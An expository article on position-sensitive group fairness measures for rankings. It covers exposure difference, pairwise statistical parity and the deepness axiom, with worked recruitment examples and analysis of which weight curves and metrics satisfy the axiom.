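# Position-sensitive fairness: why swaps near the top of a ranking should change fairness scores more than swaps lower down

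## Rankings, attention and the measurement of group fairness

Position-sensitive fairness is the idea that a measure of how fairly a ranking treats two groups should give more weight to positions near the top of the list than to those lower down. It belongs to the study of fair ranking, a branch of computer science about ten years old.

A ranking system orders a set of candidates for a reader. On a recruitment site, the candidates are applicants and the reader is an employer. On a marketplace the candidates are sellers, and on a search engine they are web pages. The system usually gives each candidate a relevance score, which estimates how well the candidate fits the job or query, and sorts the list by that score.

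The order matters because good positions are scarce and lists are often much longer than anyone will read. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,778,532 applications to 8,429 job offers on the Spanish job site InfoJobs, or about 211 applications per offer. An employer might interview five or ten of those people, so being on the list may do little good for the applicant in position 150.

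### Accuracy and fairness of exposure

Builders of ranking systems have long judged their work by accuracy, meaning how well the order serves the reader. A standard accuracy score is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. It relies on a position weight b(k), the amount of attention that a measure assigns to position k. The common choice is

b(k) = 1 / log₂(k + 1)

which gives 1 to first place, 0.631 to second and 0.5 to third. If y(k) is the relevance of the candidate at position k, then

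NDCG = [y(1)·b(1) + y(2)·b(2) + … + y(n)·b(n)] / [the same sum for the best possible order]

A list ordered from the most to the least relevant candidate scores 1. Many versions use 2^y − 1 in place of y, which gives extra credit for very good matches. The score is reliable only if the relevance figures are. This is a concern in recruitment because many candidates may be acceptable while the historical data contain only a few of them, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns.

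Accuracy concerns the reader of a ranked list, while fairness, in the sense that matters for position-sensitive measures, concerns the people or things on it. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe how LinkedIn uses one set of tests for viewers and another for candidates. In the viewer tests, LinkedIn averages NDCG over the viewers in each racial or ethnic group and flags any group whose average falls too far below the overall figure. This can show that some users get worse lists than others, but not whether the lists treat the candidates on them fairly. A system can have a high NDCG while it systematically pushes one group of candidates down, as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026).

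A small example from Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, shows how this can happen without any gross error in the relevance figures. Six people apply for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance puts all three men on top. The average difference in relevance between the groups is 0.03, yet with the logarithmic weights the women receive about 45% less attention than the men. (The paper puts the figure at 30%, but its own weights give the larger number.)

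Reordering the candidates changes who gets seen but barely reduces the ranking's accuracy for the employer, as measured by NDCG. If men and women alternate, starting with the best man, NDCG falls from 1 to 0.998 and the attention gap roughly halves. If all three women go first, NDCG is still 0.989.

Singh and Joachims used the term "exposure" for the attention a candidate receives, and described it as "the scarce resource that ranking systems allocate". They proposed finding the ranking that serves the reader best among those that satisfy a fairness constraint on exposure. The constraint could require equal average exposure for two groups, or exposure in proportion to each group's relevance. They did not expect one definition of fairness to suit every application.

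A precursor to this idea, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016), by Yang and Stoyanovich, compared a group's share of the top places with its share of the whole list at a series of cut-off points. It gave more weight to the cut-offs nearer the top because, they reasoned, a higher place benefits a candidate more, so parity matters more there. Singh and Joachims added up the attention group members get instead of counting how many are in the top places. They also noted that Biega and colleagues had independently developed a closely related idea for individuals rather than groups.

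Exposure has since moved into practical monitoring, at least on a trial basis. The EU's AI Act classes hiring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to keep monitoring them after release. For the InfoJobs project, He and colleagues built a demonstration dashboard that computes, among other figures, each gender and age group's share of the total position weight. They caution that EU courts judge discrimination case by case, and that a court could find against a system that looks fair on a given metric.

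*Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) scores each ranked list by multiplying its accuracy (NDCG) by its attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF). AWRF measures how closely the groups' shares of exposure match their target shares. Because the two are multiplied, a list with very poor fairness gets a low score even if its accuracy is high.

### Two measures and one list

A group fairness measure compares two groups. The protected group, B, is the one that has historically suffered discrimination or that an auditor has another reason to watch. The other group is A.

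The first measure is exposure difference (ED). A candidate's exposure is the position weight she receives, and a group's exposure is the average over its members. In the form that Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, give it,

ED = (average exposure of B) − (average exposure of A)

Zero is fair, and a negative value means that the protected group gets less attention per head.

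The second measure, pairwise statistical parity (PSP), has no position weights at all. It takes every pair made of one candidate from each group and records who ranks higher:

PSP = [(pairs in which B is higher) − (pairs in which B is lower)] / (all cross-group pairs)

Zero is again fair, and the values run from −1, when every B is below every A, to +1. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019) introduced the underlying condition in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*. In their example, a system should be as likely to put a French restaurant above a Mexican one as the other way round. The condition does not depend on relevance. They defend this for cases where the groups are too different to compare sensibly, or where the people who supplied the ratings lack the expertise to compare across groups.

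Other pairwise notions take qualifications into account. In *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) say pairwise fairness requires that members of the unprivileged group do not systematically rank below less-qualified members of the privileged group.

The difference between these notions matters less when all candidates are equally good, a case Schumacher and colleagues call uniform relevance. They concede that one would not expect it in practice, but it is useful to study because no candidate deserves a higher place than any other, so relevance cannot justify a gap between the groups.

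Take six equally qualified candidates, three from each group, in the order A B A B A B:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Position weight | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 |

NDCG is 1 for every order of these six people, so the orders are equally accurate, but their fairness scores differ. In this order, group B has an average exposure of (0.631 + 0.431 + 0.356) / 3 = 0.473 and group A has (1 + 0.5 + 0.387) / 3 = 0.629, so ED is −0.156.

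For PSP there are 3 × 3 = 9 cross-group pairs. The B in position 2 is above two As, the B in position 4 is above one, and the B in position 6 is above none. B is therefore ahead in three pairs and behind in six, so PSP is (3 − 6) / 9 = −0.333. B is at a disadvantage by both measures, which seems right, since each A is directly above a B.

### Two swaps

Swapping an A with the B directly below it moves the B up one place and the A down one, whether the pair is at the top of the list or at the bottom.

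| Order | ED | Change in ED | PSP | Change in PSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B (original) | −0.156 | | −0.333 | |
| B A A B A B (positions 1 and 2 swapped) | +0.090 | 0.246 | −0.111 | 0.222 |
| A B A B B A (positions 5 and 6 swapped) | −0.136 | 0.020 | −0.111 | 0.222 |

The top swap changes ED twelve times as much as the bottom swap, because the weight drops by 0.369 between first and second place but by only 0.031 between fifth and sixth. Both swaps change PSP by the same amount, because exchanging two neighbours from different groups anywhere in the list reverses exactly one of the nine pairs.

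The measures also differ on which group is worse off. After the top swap, ED is positive, which means that B now has the advantage, while PSP is still negative. With these weights and three candidates in each group, the group in first place always has the higher average exposure, whatever the order of the other five candidates. Among the orders where ED shows B at a disadvantage, A B B B A A has the ED closest to zero, at −0.060, but its PSP is +0.333, a clear advantage for B.

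Therefore, no single order of these six people brings ED to exactly zero. None brings PSP to zero either, because nine pairs cannot be split evenly. Singh and Joachims avoid this kind of problem by letting the system choose at random among several rankings and requiring fairness on average. A coin toss between A B A B A B and B A B A B A would bring both measures to zero on average.

The argument for ED is that first place might decide who gets the interview, while fifth and sixth place might be nearly interchangeable. If so, a measure that treats the two swaps alike misses most of what matters to the candidates. Schumacher and colleagues formalise this intuition as the deepness axiom, which requires the higher of two matching swaps to change the score more.

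But if the employer reads all six applications with equal care, a candidate ranked second rather than first loses very little attention, and ED greatly exaggerates the harm. PSP has the advantage of requiring no assumption about how anyone reads, although counting every reversal equally is also a substantive choice.

Researchers still use both position-weighted and unweighted measures, sometimes in the same study. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) scores accuracy over the top ten places with NDCG, which gives higher places more weight. One of its bias measures counts how many places a text moves when its gendered wording changes, so a move from second to first counts the same as a move from 102nd to 101st. The study also checks how much of the top ten stays the same.

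We can work out mathematically how a measure behaves once its weights are fixed, but not which weights describe real readers. Schumacher and colleagues adopt the logarithmic curve because it is common, falls smoothly and has convenient theoretical properties. None of these reasons comes from observing how people read lists. In their definition of group exposure, He and colleagues allow the weights to come from either records of how often recruiters inspect each position or a theoretical curve.

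Swapping first and second place changes ED more than swapping fifth and sixth only if attention falls by more between the top two places than between the bottom two. If the six weights fell in equal steps, say 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, both swaps would change ED by 0.067, even though first place would still be the best one to have. Whether attention falls more steeply near the top depends on how people read.

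## The deepness axiom and the position weights that satisfy it

The deepness axiom began in document retrieval, the study of search engines. Researchers there compare systems by scoring the lists they return, but the many available scores often give conflicting results. One way to choose a score is to write down simple cases in which the better list seems obvious and work out which scores rate it higher. Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, favour this method because its results do not depend on a dataset, whereas a test on real users may reflect who those users happened to be.

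Their paper restates five constraints that Amigó and two other colleagues had proposed in 2013:

- Priority: the score rises when a more relevant document changes places with a less relevant one above it.
- Deepness: such a swap between neighbours raises the score by more if it happens nearer the top. The 2018 paper also calls this top-heaviness.
- Deepness threshold: in a long enough list, one relevant document at the top beats many relevant documents far down.
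- Closeness threshold: in a short enough list, several relevant documents slightly lower down beat one at the top.
- Confidence: the score falls when a system adds an irrelevant document to the end of the list.

Schumacher and colleagues adapted all of these except priority directly from the retrieval work for their set of thirteen properties for fairness measures. Lutz, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) had already presented thirteen properties in *Evaluating Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* at a conference on computational social science. Such checks are still far from routine. Rampisela (2025) complains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers propose many fairness measures and then use them without studying how they behave.

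### The two versions of the axiom

Take a ranking r, write y(k) for the relevance of whatever is at position k, and choose two positions i < j. We can swap the items at i and i+1, or we can leave those alone and swap the items at j and j+1. If Q is the accuracy score, the retrieval version of deepness is:

if y(i) = y(j) < y(i+1) = y(j+1), then Q(r after the swap at i) > Q(r after the swap at j)

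In both places a less relevant document sits directly above a more relevant one, so either swap corrects a mistake. Correcting the higher mistake must produce the better list. Both swaps start from the same ranking, so comparing the final scores is the same as comparing the gains.

The fairness version puts group membership where the retrieval version has a mistake. Suppose that y(i) = y(j) and y(i+1) = y(j+1), that the candidates at i and j belong to one group, and that the candidates at i+1 and j+1 belong to the other. A fairness measure m satisfies deepness if, in every such case,

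|m(r) − m(r after the swap at i)| > |m(r) − m(r after the swap at j)|

The axiom uses absolute values because neither order of the two groups is correct. A swap may move a B above an A or an A above a B, and the axiom concerns only how much the score changes.

Deepness alone does not guarantee that a higher place counts as an advantage. A measure with position weights 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which rise down the list by smaller and smaller steps, would pass the axiom even though it scores last place as the best. Schumacher and colleagues therefore need a separate property, monotonicity, which requires the score to shift in B's favour when a B is lifted over an A who is no more relevant.

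The equal-relevance condition prevents relevance from determining the comparison. Before normalisation, swapping two neighbours changes NDCG by the drop in weight between their positions times their difference in relevance. With logarithmic weights, swapping the top two documents adds only 0.037 if their relevance differs by 0.1, while swapping the fifth and sixth adds 0.061 if theirs differs by 2. Some fairness measures also multiply exposure by relevance, so a large difference in relevance low in the list could outweigh a small one at the top in those measures too.

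The two swaps must also go in the same direction, because some measures change by different amounts for a gain and an equal loss. The exposure ratio, for example, divides group B's average exposure by group A's. Suppose both averages are 0.5. A swap that moves 0.05 from A to B raises the ratio from 1 to 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, a change of 0.22. Moving the same amount from B to A lowers the ratio to 0.82, a change of 0.18.

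The retrieval version also assumes that no single document satisfies the reader completely, so another relevant one is always worth having. Otherwise a perfect first result could make everything below it worthless, and no later swap would matter. Exposure measures make a similar simplification by giving position 4 the same weight whoever is in the first three places, even though an employer who likes the first candidate might stop reading there.

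The conditions also rule out overlapping swaps. If j were i+1, the candidate at i+1 would have to belong both to the same group as the candidate at i and to the other group, which is impossible. (In the retrieval version, a document would have to be more relevant than itself.) So the axiom compares the swap of first and second place only with swaps of third and fourth place or lower, not with the swap of second and third.

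### How much the axiom adds

Deepness is a much stronger assumption than the principles that nobody disputes. Ferrante, Ferro and Maistro (2015), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Utility-oriented Measurements of Retrieval Effectiveness*, try to build a theory of accuracy scores from as few assumptions as possible. They assume only that a score should not fall when a more relevant document replaces a less relevant one or moves up past one. For many pairs of lists, these two principles don't determine which list should score higher.

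Ferrante and colleagues give an example with five results, two of them relevant. In one list, the relevant documents are in positions 2 and 4. In a second list, the higher one has moved up to position 1 and the lower one has moved down to position 5. They conclude that nobody can say in advance whether the gain makes up for the loss.

Under the deepness axiom, a list with relevant documents in positions 1 and 5 scores higher than one with relevant documents in positions 2 and 4. Each can be made with one swap from a third list, which has relevant documents in positions 2 and 5. Swapping the documents in positions 1 and 2 gives the first list, and swapping those in positions 4 and 5 gives the second. The axiom makes the first swap worth more because it is nearer the top.

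The same lists can be used to compare groups of equally qualified people. In both A B A B A and B A A A B, each group is ahead in three of the six cross-group pairs, so PSP is 0. ED, with the logarithmic weights, is −0.098 for the first order and +0.173 for the second. A person can find both orders fair without making an obvious mistake if she does not accept that moving from second to first place is worth more than moving from fifth to fourth.

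For this reason Ferrante and colleagues treat top-heaviness as a property that scores have to different degrees, in cases the basic principles don't settle, rather than requiring it in advance. That seems more careful than calling deepness an axiom, which suggests a requirement that any sensible measure must meet, when deepness is a substantive assumption about how the value of a place changes down the list.

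### Why the weight drops must shrink

We can work out exactly what the axiom requires for ED. Let |A| and |B| be the numbers of candidates in groups A and B, and let d(k) = b(k) − b(k+1) be the drop in weight after position k. Suppose a candidate from A is at position k and one from B is directly below.

After the swap, the B has weight b(k) where she had b(k+1), so the total exposure of group B rises by d(k) and its average rises by d(k)/|B|. The A loses the same amount, so the average of group A falls by d(k)/|A|. Nobody else moves. ED is the first average minus the second, so it rises by

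d(k)/|B| + d(k)/|A| = [b(k) − b(k+1)] × (1/|B| + 1/|A|)

If the B starts above the A, ED falls by the same amount. With three candidates in each group, the last factor is 0.667, which reproduces the changes of 0.246 and 0.020 for the top and bottom swaps in A B A B A B.

The group sizes are the same for every swap in a given list, so they cancel when we compare two swaps from that list, but not when we compare swaps from different lists. In a list of 100 people with a single B, moving her from sixth to fifth place changes ED by 0.031. In a list with 50 people from each group, swapping the people in first and second place changes it by only 0.015. This is why the axiom compares two swaps of the same starting ranking.

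With falling weights, then, ED satisfies deepness exactly when d(i) is larger than d(j) for every j at least two places below i. Falling weights by themselves guarantee only that every drop is above zero. For example, the weights 1, 0.98, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 fall at every place, and might describe an employer who reads three applications carefully and then loses patience. But the drop is 0.30 between third and fourth place and only 0.02 between first and second, so swapping third and fourth changes ED fifteen times as much as swapping first and second.

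Schumacher and colleagues motivate the axiom by observing that users tend to focus on higher ranks. This supports weights that decrease down the ranking, but not the further requirement that the drops between adjacent positions get smaller. Their proof relies on that requirement when they argue that the exposure measures satisfy the axiom because the weights are "strictly monotonically decreasing and convex".

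Convex here means that the drops in weight from one position to the next never grow down the ranking. Taken literally, this condition is too weak, because weights that fall in equal steps are convex but fail the axiom. The axiom requires the drops to get strictly smaller. The logarithmic weights meet this requirement, so the theorem is right for the measures as the paper defines them.

Convexity is also stronger than the axiom requires in another respect. The axiom doesn't compare neighbouring drops, so a drop can be slightly larger than the one before it. For example, the weights 1, 0.80, 0.59, 0.49, 0.38 and 0.33 satisfy the axiom even though their drops of 0.20, 0.21, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.05 make them non-convex.

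Suppose readers start at the top of the ranking and stop at some point. If b(k) is the share of readers who reach position k, then the drop d(k) is the share who stop right after it. Deepness then means that more readers stop after the first candidate than after the third, more after the second than after the fourth, and so on. Under the logarithmic weights, 37% of readers would stop after the first candidate, 13% after the second, 7% after the third and 4% after the fourth.

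### Families of weights

The table shows how much the weight drops at four places in the list for the curves that appear most often, plus two simple ones for comparison. The linear weights are for a list of 20.

| Weights | b(k) | 1st to 2nd | 3rd to 4th | 5th to 6th | 10th to 11th | Deepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |
| Linear | 1 − (k − 1)/20 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | fails |
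| Logarithmic | 1/log₂(k + 1) | 0.369 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.010 | passes |
| Reciprocal | 1/k | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.009 | passes |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 0.8^(k − 1) | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.027 | passes |
| Geometric, p = 0.95 | 0.95^(k − 1) | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.032 | passes |

With uniform weights, every candidate gets the same exposure, so ED is 0 for every order of a complete list and cannot detect unfairness in the order.

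Linear weights are more interesting, because they turn ED into PSP. If the weights fall by s at each step and the list has n candidates, then

ED = s × (n/2) × PSP

With linear weights, ED is s times the gap between the two groups' average positions. When every B is above every A, that gap is n/2 and PSP is 1, so the formula holds. Swapping two neighbours from different groups changes the gap by 1/|A| + 1/|B|, which equals n/(|A| × |B|), and changes PSP by 2/(|A| × |B|). The change in the gap is therefore always n/2 times the change in PSP. Such swaps can produce any order, so ED and PSP stay in proportion.

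For six candidates and position weights that fall in steps of 0.1, ED is 0.3 times PSP. For example, the order A B A B A B has a PSP of −0.333 and an ED of −0.1. ED and PSP therefore disagree because the usual weights are curved, not because one uses positions and the other counts pairs. Someone who believes that attention falls in equal steps can use either measure.

The logarithmic weights satisfy the deepness axiom because they fall by less at each step down the ranking. Their slope at position x is −ln 2 / [(x + 1) × (ln(x + 1))²], which gets closer to zero as x increases because both factors in the denominator grow. The reciprocal weights also satisfy it, since the drop from position k to k + 1 is 1/(k(k + 1)), which shrinks as k increases.

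The geometric weights come from rank-biased precision (RBP), an accuracy score based on a simple model of reading. As Amigó and colleagues explain, RBP's parameter p represents the reader's patience, the probability that she goes on to the next document. If p is 0.8, everyone sees the first document, 80% see the second, and 64% see the third. The share of readers drops by (1 − p) × p^(k − 1) after position k, so each drop is p times the one before it.

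This is the only family in the table whose deepness follows from an explicit assumption about behaviour. If the chance of quitting is the same at every position, fewer people quit further down because fewer are left. If the chance rises sharply at some point, such as the end of a page, the drops in weight need not keep shrinking.

The axiom requires the drops in weight between adjacent positions to get smaller down the ranking, but it doesn't set by how much. The first drop is 12 times the fifth with logarithmic weights and 15 times with reciprocal weights. With geometric weights, it is 2.4 times the fifth at p = 0.8 and only 1.2 times at p = 0.95. At p = 0.999 the first drop would exceed the fifth by only 0.4%, and the measure would still pass. So a measure that passes may change by nearly the same amount for a swap at the top as for one at the bottom.

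Ferrante and colleagues measure top-heaviness with what they call the balancing index. They compare two lists of n results. The first has a single relevant document, in first place. The second has relevant documents from position b to the end and none above b. The index is the largest b for which the second list scores at least as well as the first. With several grades of relevance, the relevant document in the first list has the highest grade and those in the second have the lowest. A low index means that many relevant documents lower down are needed to make up for not having one in first place.

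For RBP with p = 0.8 and a long list, the index is 8, which means that relevant documents in every position from the eighth onwards just make up for one at the top. For the logarithmic weights and a list of 100, the index is 94, so the last seven positions together outweigh the first. Expected reciprocal rank, which models a reader who stops once she is satisfied, has an index of 1 at every length in the authors' calculations, so even relevant documents in all the remaining positions cannot compensate for an irrelevant one at the top.

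Ferrante and colleagues therefore describe NDCG as not strongly top-heavy. Its logarithmic weights fall steeply at first but soon level off, and position 100 still has a weight of 0.150. The geometric weights with p = 0.8 fall less at the first step but keep falling towards zero. Whether a measure is top-heavy thus depends on whether one considers swaps between neighbours or the total weight of the bottom of the list.

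### Cutoffs and flat tops

Many measures ignore everything below a cutoff, often tenth place. This breaks the axiom even if the weights above the cutoff follow a suitable curve. With logarithmic weights, tenth place has a weight of 0.289. If the measure stops there, eleventh place has a weight of 0, and swapping the two moves 0.289 of exposure from one candidate to the other. Swapping second and third place moves only 0.131. Among swaps of adjacent places, only the swap of first and second moves more exposure than the swap at the cutoff.

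Other curves have the same problem to a lesser extent. The swap at the cutoff changes the score by 0.100 with reciprocal weights and by 0.134 with geometric weights and p = 0.8. In both cases, only the top two swaps change the score more.

Precision at 10, the share of relevant documents among the first ten, gives all ten positions the same weight, so the only adjacent swap that can change it is between tenth and eleventh place. Amigó and colleagues note that precision at a cutoff fails both priority and deepness because it ignores the order of the documents above the cutoff. They say that NDCG with a cutoff satisfies both. This is true for swaps above the cutoff, but in a list longer than ten, NDCG at 10 fails deepness at the boundary, where swapping tenth and eleventh place can change the score more than a swap higher up. It also fails priority below the cutoff, where correcting a mistake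 doesn't change the score.

An easy way to remove the jump is to subtract the weight of eleventh place, 0.279, from each of the first ten weights. First place then has 0.721, second 0.352 and tenth 0.010, and the curve reaches zero at the cutoff. The differences between those ten weights stay the same, so swaps among the first ten have the same effect as before, while swapping tenth and eleventh place now moves only 0.010. The measure still does not strictly satisfy the axiom because, as with any cutoff, all swaps entirely below it have the same effect, zero.

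But the jump may be what we want when a process has a hard threshold. Suppose an employer always interviews exactly the first ten applicants. The only swap of adjacent places that matters to applicants is then the one between tenth and eleventh, but a measure that satisfies deepness would wrongly give more weight to swaps higher up. The same problem arises on a site that shows ten results per page, if most of its users never open the second page. The axiom suits processes in which attention falls gradually.

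A measure with a threshold can also satisfy the axiom. Schumacher and colleagues distinguish lists that include the whole population from lists that a system has already narrowed down, as a search engine does. In a narrowed list of ten, the person who came eleventh gets no exposure, so the difference in exposure between tenth and eleventh place is again 0.289. The measure still satisfies deepness because the axiom covers only swaps within the list. If we counted the eleventh person as ranked, the measure would violate it.

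An older version of NDCG, in the form that Ferrante and colleagues use, divides relevance by the logarithm of the position, with no discount for positions up to the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the first five weights are 1, 1, 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431. Swapping first and second place therefore has no effect, while swapping third and fourth place changes each item's weight by 0.131.

The problem is worse with base 10, where the first ten places all have a weight of 1 and the first drop, of 0.040, comes between tenth and eleventh place. The now common formula 1/log₂(k + 1) avoids this by moving the curve up one place. If a study reports "NDCG" or "logarithmic weights" without giving the formula, readers can't tell whether the measure reacts to a change in first place at all.

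### One candidate at the top or many further down

The two threshold properties concern a different trade-off, between a good place for one member of a group and a place on the list for many. Suppose a list ranks 2N equally qualified people. One version has a single B in first place, followed by 2N − 1 As. The other has N As followed by N Bs. Which version is better for group B?

Under the retrieval constraints, several relevant documents lower down should score higher than one at the top if the list is short, because the reader will look at all of it and find more relevant documents that way. "Short" has to mean at least N = 2, since N = 1 would contradict priority. The single document at the top should score higher when the list is long, because the reader will never reach the others.

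Schumacher and colleagues kept the names of the two properties but reversed the outcomes, so a reader who knows the terms from one literature will misread them in the other. Their closeness threshold requires the single B at the top to outweigh the N Bs at the bottom in short enough lists, and their deepness threshold requires the N Bs to outweigh the single B in every list beyond some length. They reason that including more members of the protected group should count for more in a longer ranking.

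For ED the outcome depends on one sum. These properties concern lists that include only part of a population, so |A| and |B| now count everyone who could have appeared. Let S(N) = b(N+1) + … + b(2N) be the total weight of the lower half. With the single B on top,

ED = b(1)/|B| − [b(2) + … + b(2N)]/|A|

and with the N Bs at the bottom,

ED = S(N)/|B| − [b(1) + … + b(N)]/|A|

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1/|A| + 1/|B|) × [b(1) − S(N)]. The single B at the top therefore outweighs the many lower down as long as S(N), the total weight of the lower half, is less than b(1), the weight of first place. Since b(1) is 1 in all three curves below, the lower ones outweigh it wherever the table shows a value above 1.

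| N | List length | Logarithmic | Reciprocal | Geometric, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.931 | 0.583 | 1.152 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.174 | 0.617 | 1.249 |
| 6 | 12 | 1.788 | 0.653 | 0.967 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.497 | 0.669 | 0.479 |

With logarithmic weights, the N places in the lower half together outweigh the top place from N = 3 onward. Each of them has a weight of at least 1/log₂(2N + 1), so their sum S(N) is at least N/log₂(2N + 1), which is 1.07 for N = 3 and grows with N. Logarithmic weights therefore meet both thresholds in the fairness version. In the retrieval version they meet the closeness threshold but fail the deepness threshold, which agrees with what Amigó and colleagues report for NDCG.

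With reciprocal weights, S(N) rises towards ln 2, about 0.693, which is less than the top position's weight of 1. The single B at the top therefore outweighs the lower half at every length.

With geometric weights and p = 0.8, the winner changes twice. The many win from N = 2 to N = 5, and the one at the top wins in every list from N = 6 onwards. The retrieval constraints describe this pattern, and Amigó and colleagues credit RBP with satisfying both of them because it accounts for the reader's limited patience. But the pattern depends on p. For geometric weights, S(N) equals p^N × (1 − p^N)/(1 − p), which exceeds 1 for some N only if p is above about 0.755. If p is lower, meaning the reader is less patient, the one at the top always wins. With p = 0.95, the many stay ahead up to N = 57, in a list of 114.

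The fairness version of the closeness threshold is easy to satisfy. It holds if the single B wins at N = 1, where the comparison is between the orders B A and A B, so any position weights that decrease from first to second place satisfy it. The fairness version of the deepness threshold is harder to satisfy and harder to defend.

In a list of 100, logarithmic weights give fifty women in the last fifty places about eight times the total exposure of one woman in first place. With p = 0.8, the fifty together have less than a ten-thousandth of her exposure. If an employer reads the top few applications and stops, the fifty women gain nothing from being on the list, while the woman in first place at least has her application read. If the list is a pool from which someone will later draw, being on it could matter a lot, and the measure should no longer count attention.

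This requirement is in tension with the reason for weighting positions. For the many to win in every long list, the lower half must always outweigh first place, so the total weight has to grow without limit as the list gets longer. If b(k) is the share of readers who reach position k, the total weight is the average number of candidates a reader looks at. With p = 0.8, that average is five, however long the list. With logarithmic weights, it is about 21 in a list of 100 and about 123 in a list of 1,000.

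## Which fairness measures pass and fail the axiom

Schumacher and colleagues test eleven measures against the deepness axiom, and six pass. Ten of the eleven use the same logarithmic position weights, but four of those ten fail, so position weights alone do not guarantee that a measure passes.

In the table, E is a group's average exposure, Y is its average relevance, and C is the average of exposure times relevance across its members. For the measures that compare shares, P(k) is group B's share of the top k places and p is its target share, usually its share of the population.

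| Measure | What it computes | Deepness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure difference (ED) | E(B) − E(A) | passes |
| Exposure ratio (ER) | E(B) / E(A) | passes |
| Disparate treatment difference (DTD) | E(B)/Y(B) − E(A)/Y(A) | passes |
| Disparate treatment ratio (DTR) | E(B)/Y(B) divided by E(A)/Y(A) | passes |
| Disparate impact difference (DID) | C(B)/Y(B) − C(A)/Y(A) | passes, if relevance is above zero |
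| Disparate impact ratio (DIR) | C(B)/Y(B) divided by C(A)/Y(A) | passes, if relevance is above zero |
| Pairwise statistical parity (PSP) | share of cross-group pairs with B higher, minus share with B lower | fails |
| Normalised discounted difference (rND) | sum of b(k) × the size of P(k) − p | fails |
| Normalised discounted ratio (rRD) | the same sum for the ratio of Bs to As | fails |
| Normalised discounted KL divergence (rKL) | the same sum for the KL divergence of the top-k shares from the target | fails |
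| Attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF) | divergence between exposure shares and target shares | fails |

The three prefix measures (rND, rRD and rKL) also divide the sum by its largest possible value. Schumacher and colleagues subtract these three and AWRF from 1 so that a lower score means a less fair list. Neither step affects which of two swaps changes the score more.

### The exposure measures

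ED passes because a swap changes it in proportion to the drop in weight between the two positions, and with logarithmic weights those drops shrink further down the list. The exposure ratio passes because it always rises with B's exposure. Both swaps start from the same list and go in the same direction, so any such score changes more for the swap that moves more exposure.

In the order A B A B A B, for example, ER is 0.751. Swapping first and second place raises it by 0.426, and swapping fifth and sixth raises it by 0.029. The first increase is about 15 times the second, compared with 12 times for ED, because the ratio grows faster as group A's exposure shrinks.

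The other four exposure measures take relevance into account. Singh and Joachims proposed two ways to do this. Disparate treatment measures whether each group's exposure is proportional to its relevance. Disparate impact does the same for clicks, which are modeled as exposure times relevance.

DTD and DID can disagree about which group is worse off. Suppose every A in A B A B A B has relevance 0.8 and every B has 0.4. DTD is then 0.473/0.4 − 0.629/0.8 = +0.395, so B gets more exposure than its relevance warrants. But DID is −0.156, the same as ED. In a complete list, C/Y is the group's average exposure, weighted by each member's relevance. If all members of a group are equally relevant, this is the ordinary average. DID therefore ignores the difference in relevance between the groups in this example, unlike DTD.

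Both pass the axiom. A swap that lifts a B over an A changes DTD by the weight drop times a factor that depends only on the group sizes and average relevances. For DID the factor is

(relevance of the B) / (total relevance of group B) + (relevance of the A) / (total relevance of group A)

Matching swaps involve candidates of equal relevance, so this factor is the same for both, and which change is larger depends only on the weight drop.

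The one exception is when the four candidates in the two swaps all have zero relevance. DID and DIR then don't change, so the axiom's strict inequality fails. Schumacher and colleagues prove deepness only for equally relevant candidates, although their definition of the axiom also covers other cases. The exception hardly matters for a shortlist of qualified applicants, but it could matter in document search, where many results may be irrelevant.

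### Pairs and prefixes

PSP fails the axiom because it changes by the same amount wherever neighbours from different groups swap places, as the two swaps in A B A B A B showed.

It is more surprising that the prefix measures fail, since their inventors wanted to give more weight to the top. In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, Yang and Stoyanovich compute group shares in the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on, and divide each deviation from the target by log₂(k), where k is the length of the prefix. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls this discount a natural way to make proportional representation sensitive to rank.

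But the discount only makes the top 10 count for more than the top 20, and the order within the top 10 does not affect the score. Swapping neighbours at positions k and k+1 changes only the membership of the top k, so it can affect the score only if k is a cutoff. With cutoffs at every tenth place, swapping tenth and eleventh place usually changes the score, but 90 of the 99 possible adjacent swaps in a list of 100 cannot, including the swap of first and second place.

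Yang and Stoyanovich illustrate degrees of unfairness with three lists of ten people. One has five men followed by five women, and another alternates men and women. If the first cutoff is 10, the sum in the formula is zero for both lists.

Later studies have used even coarser cutoffs. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), which tests methods for estimating these scores, uses cutoffs at 50, 100, 500 and 1,000. It uses discounted measures because users pay more attention to documents near the top, but with these cutoffs, moving a document from 50th place to first does not change the scores.

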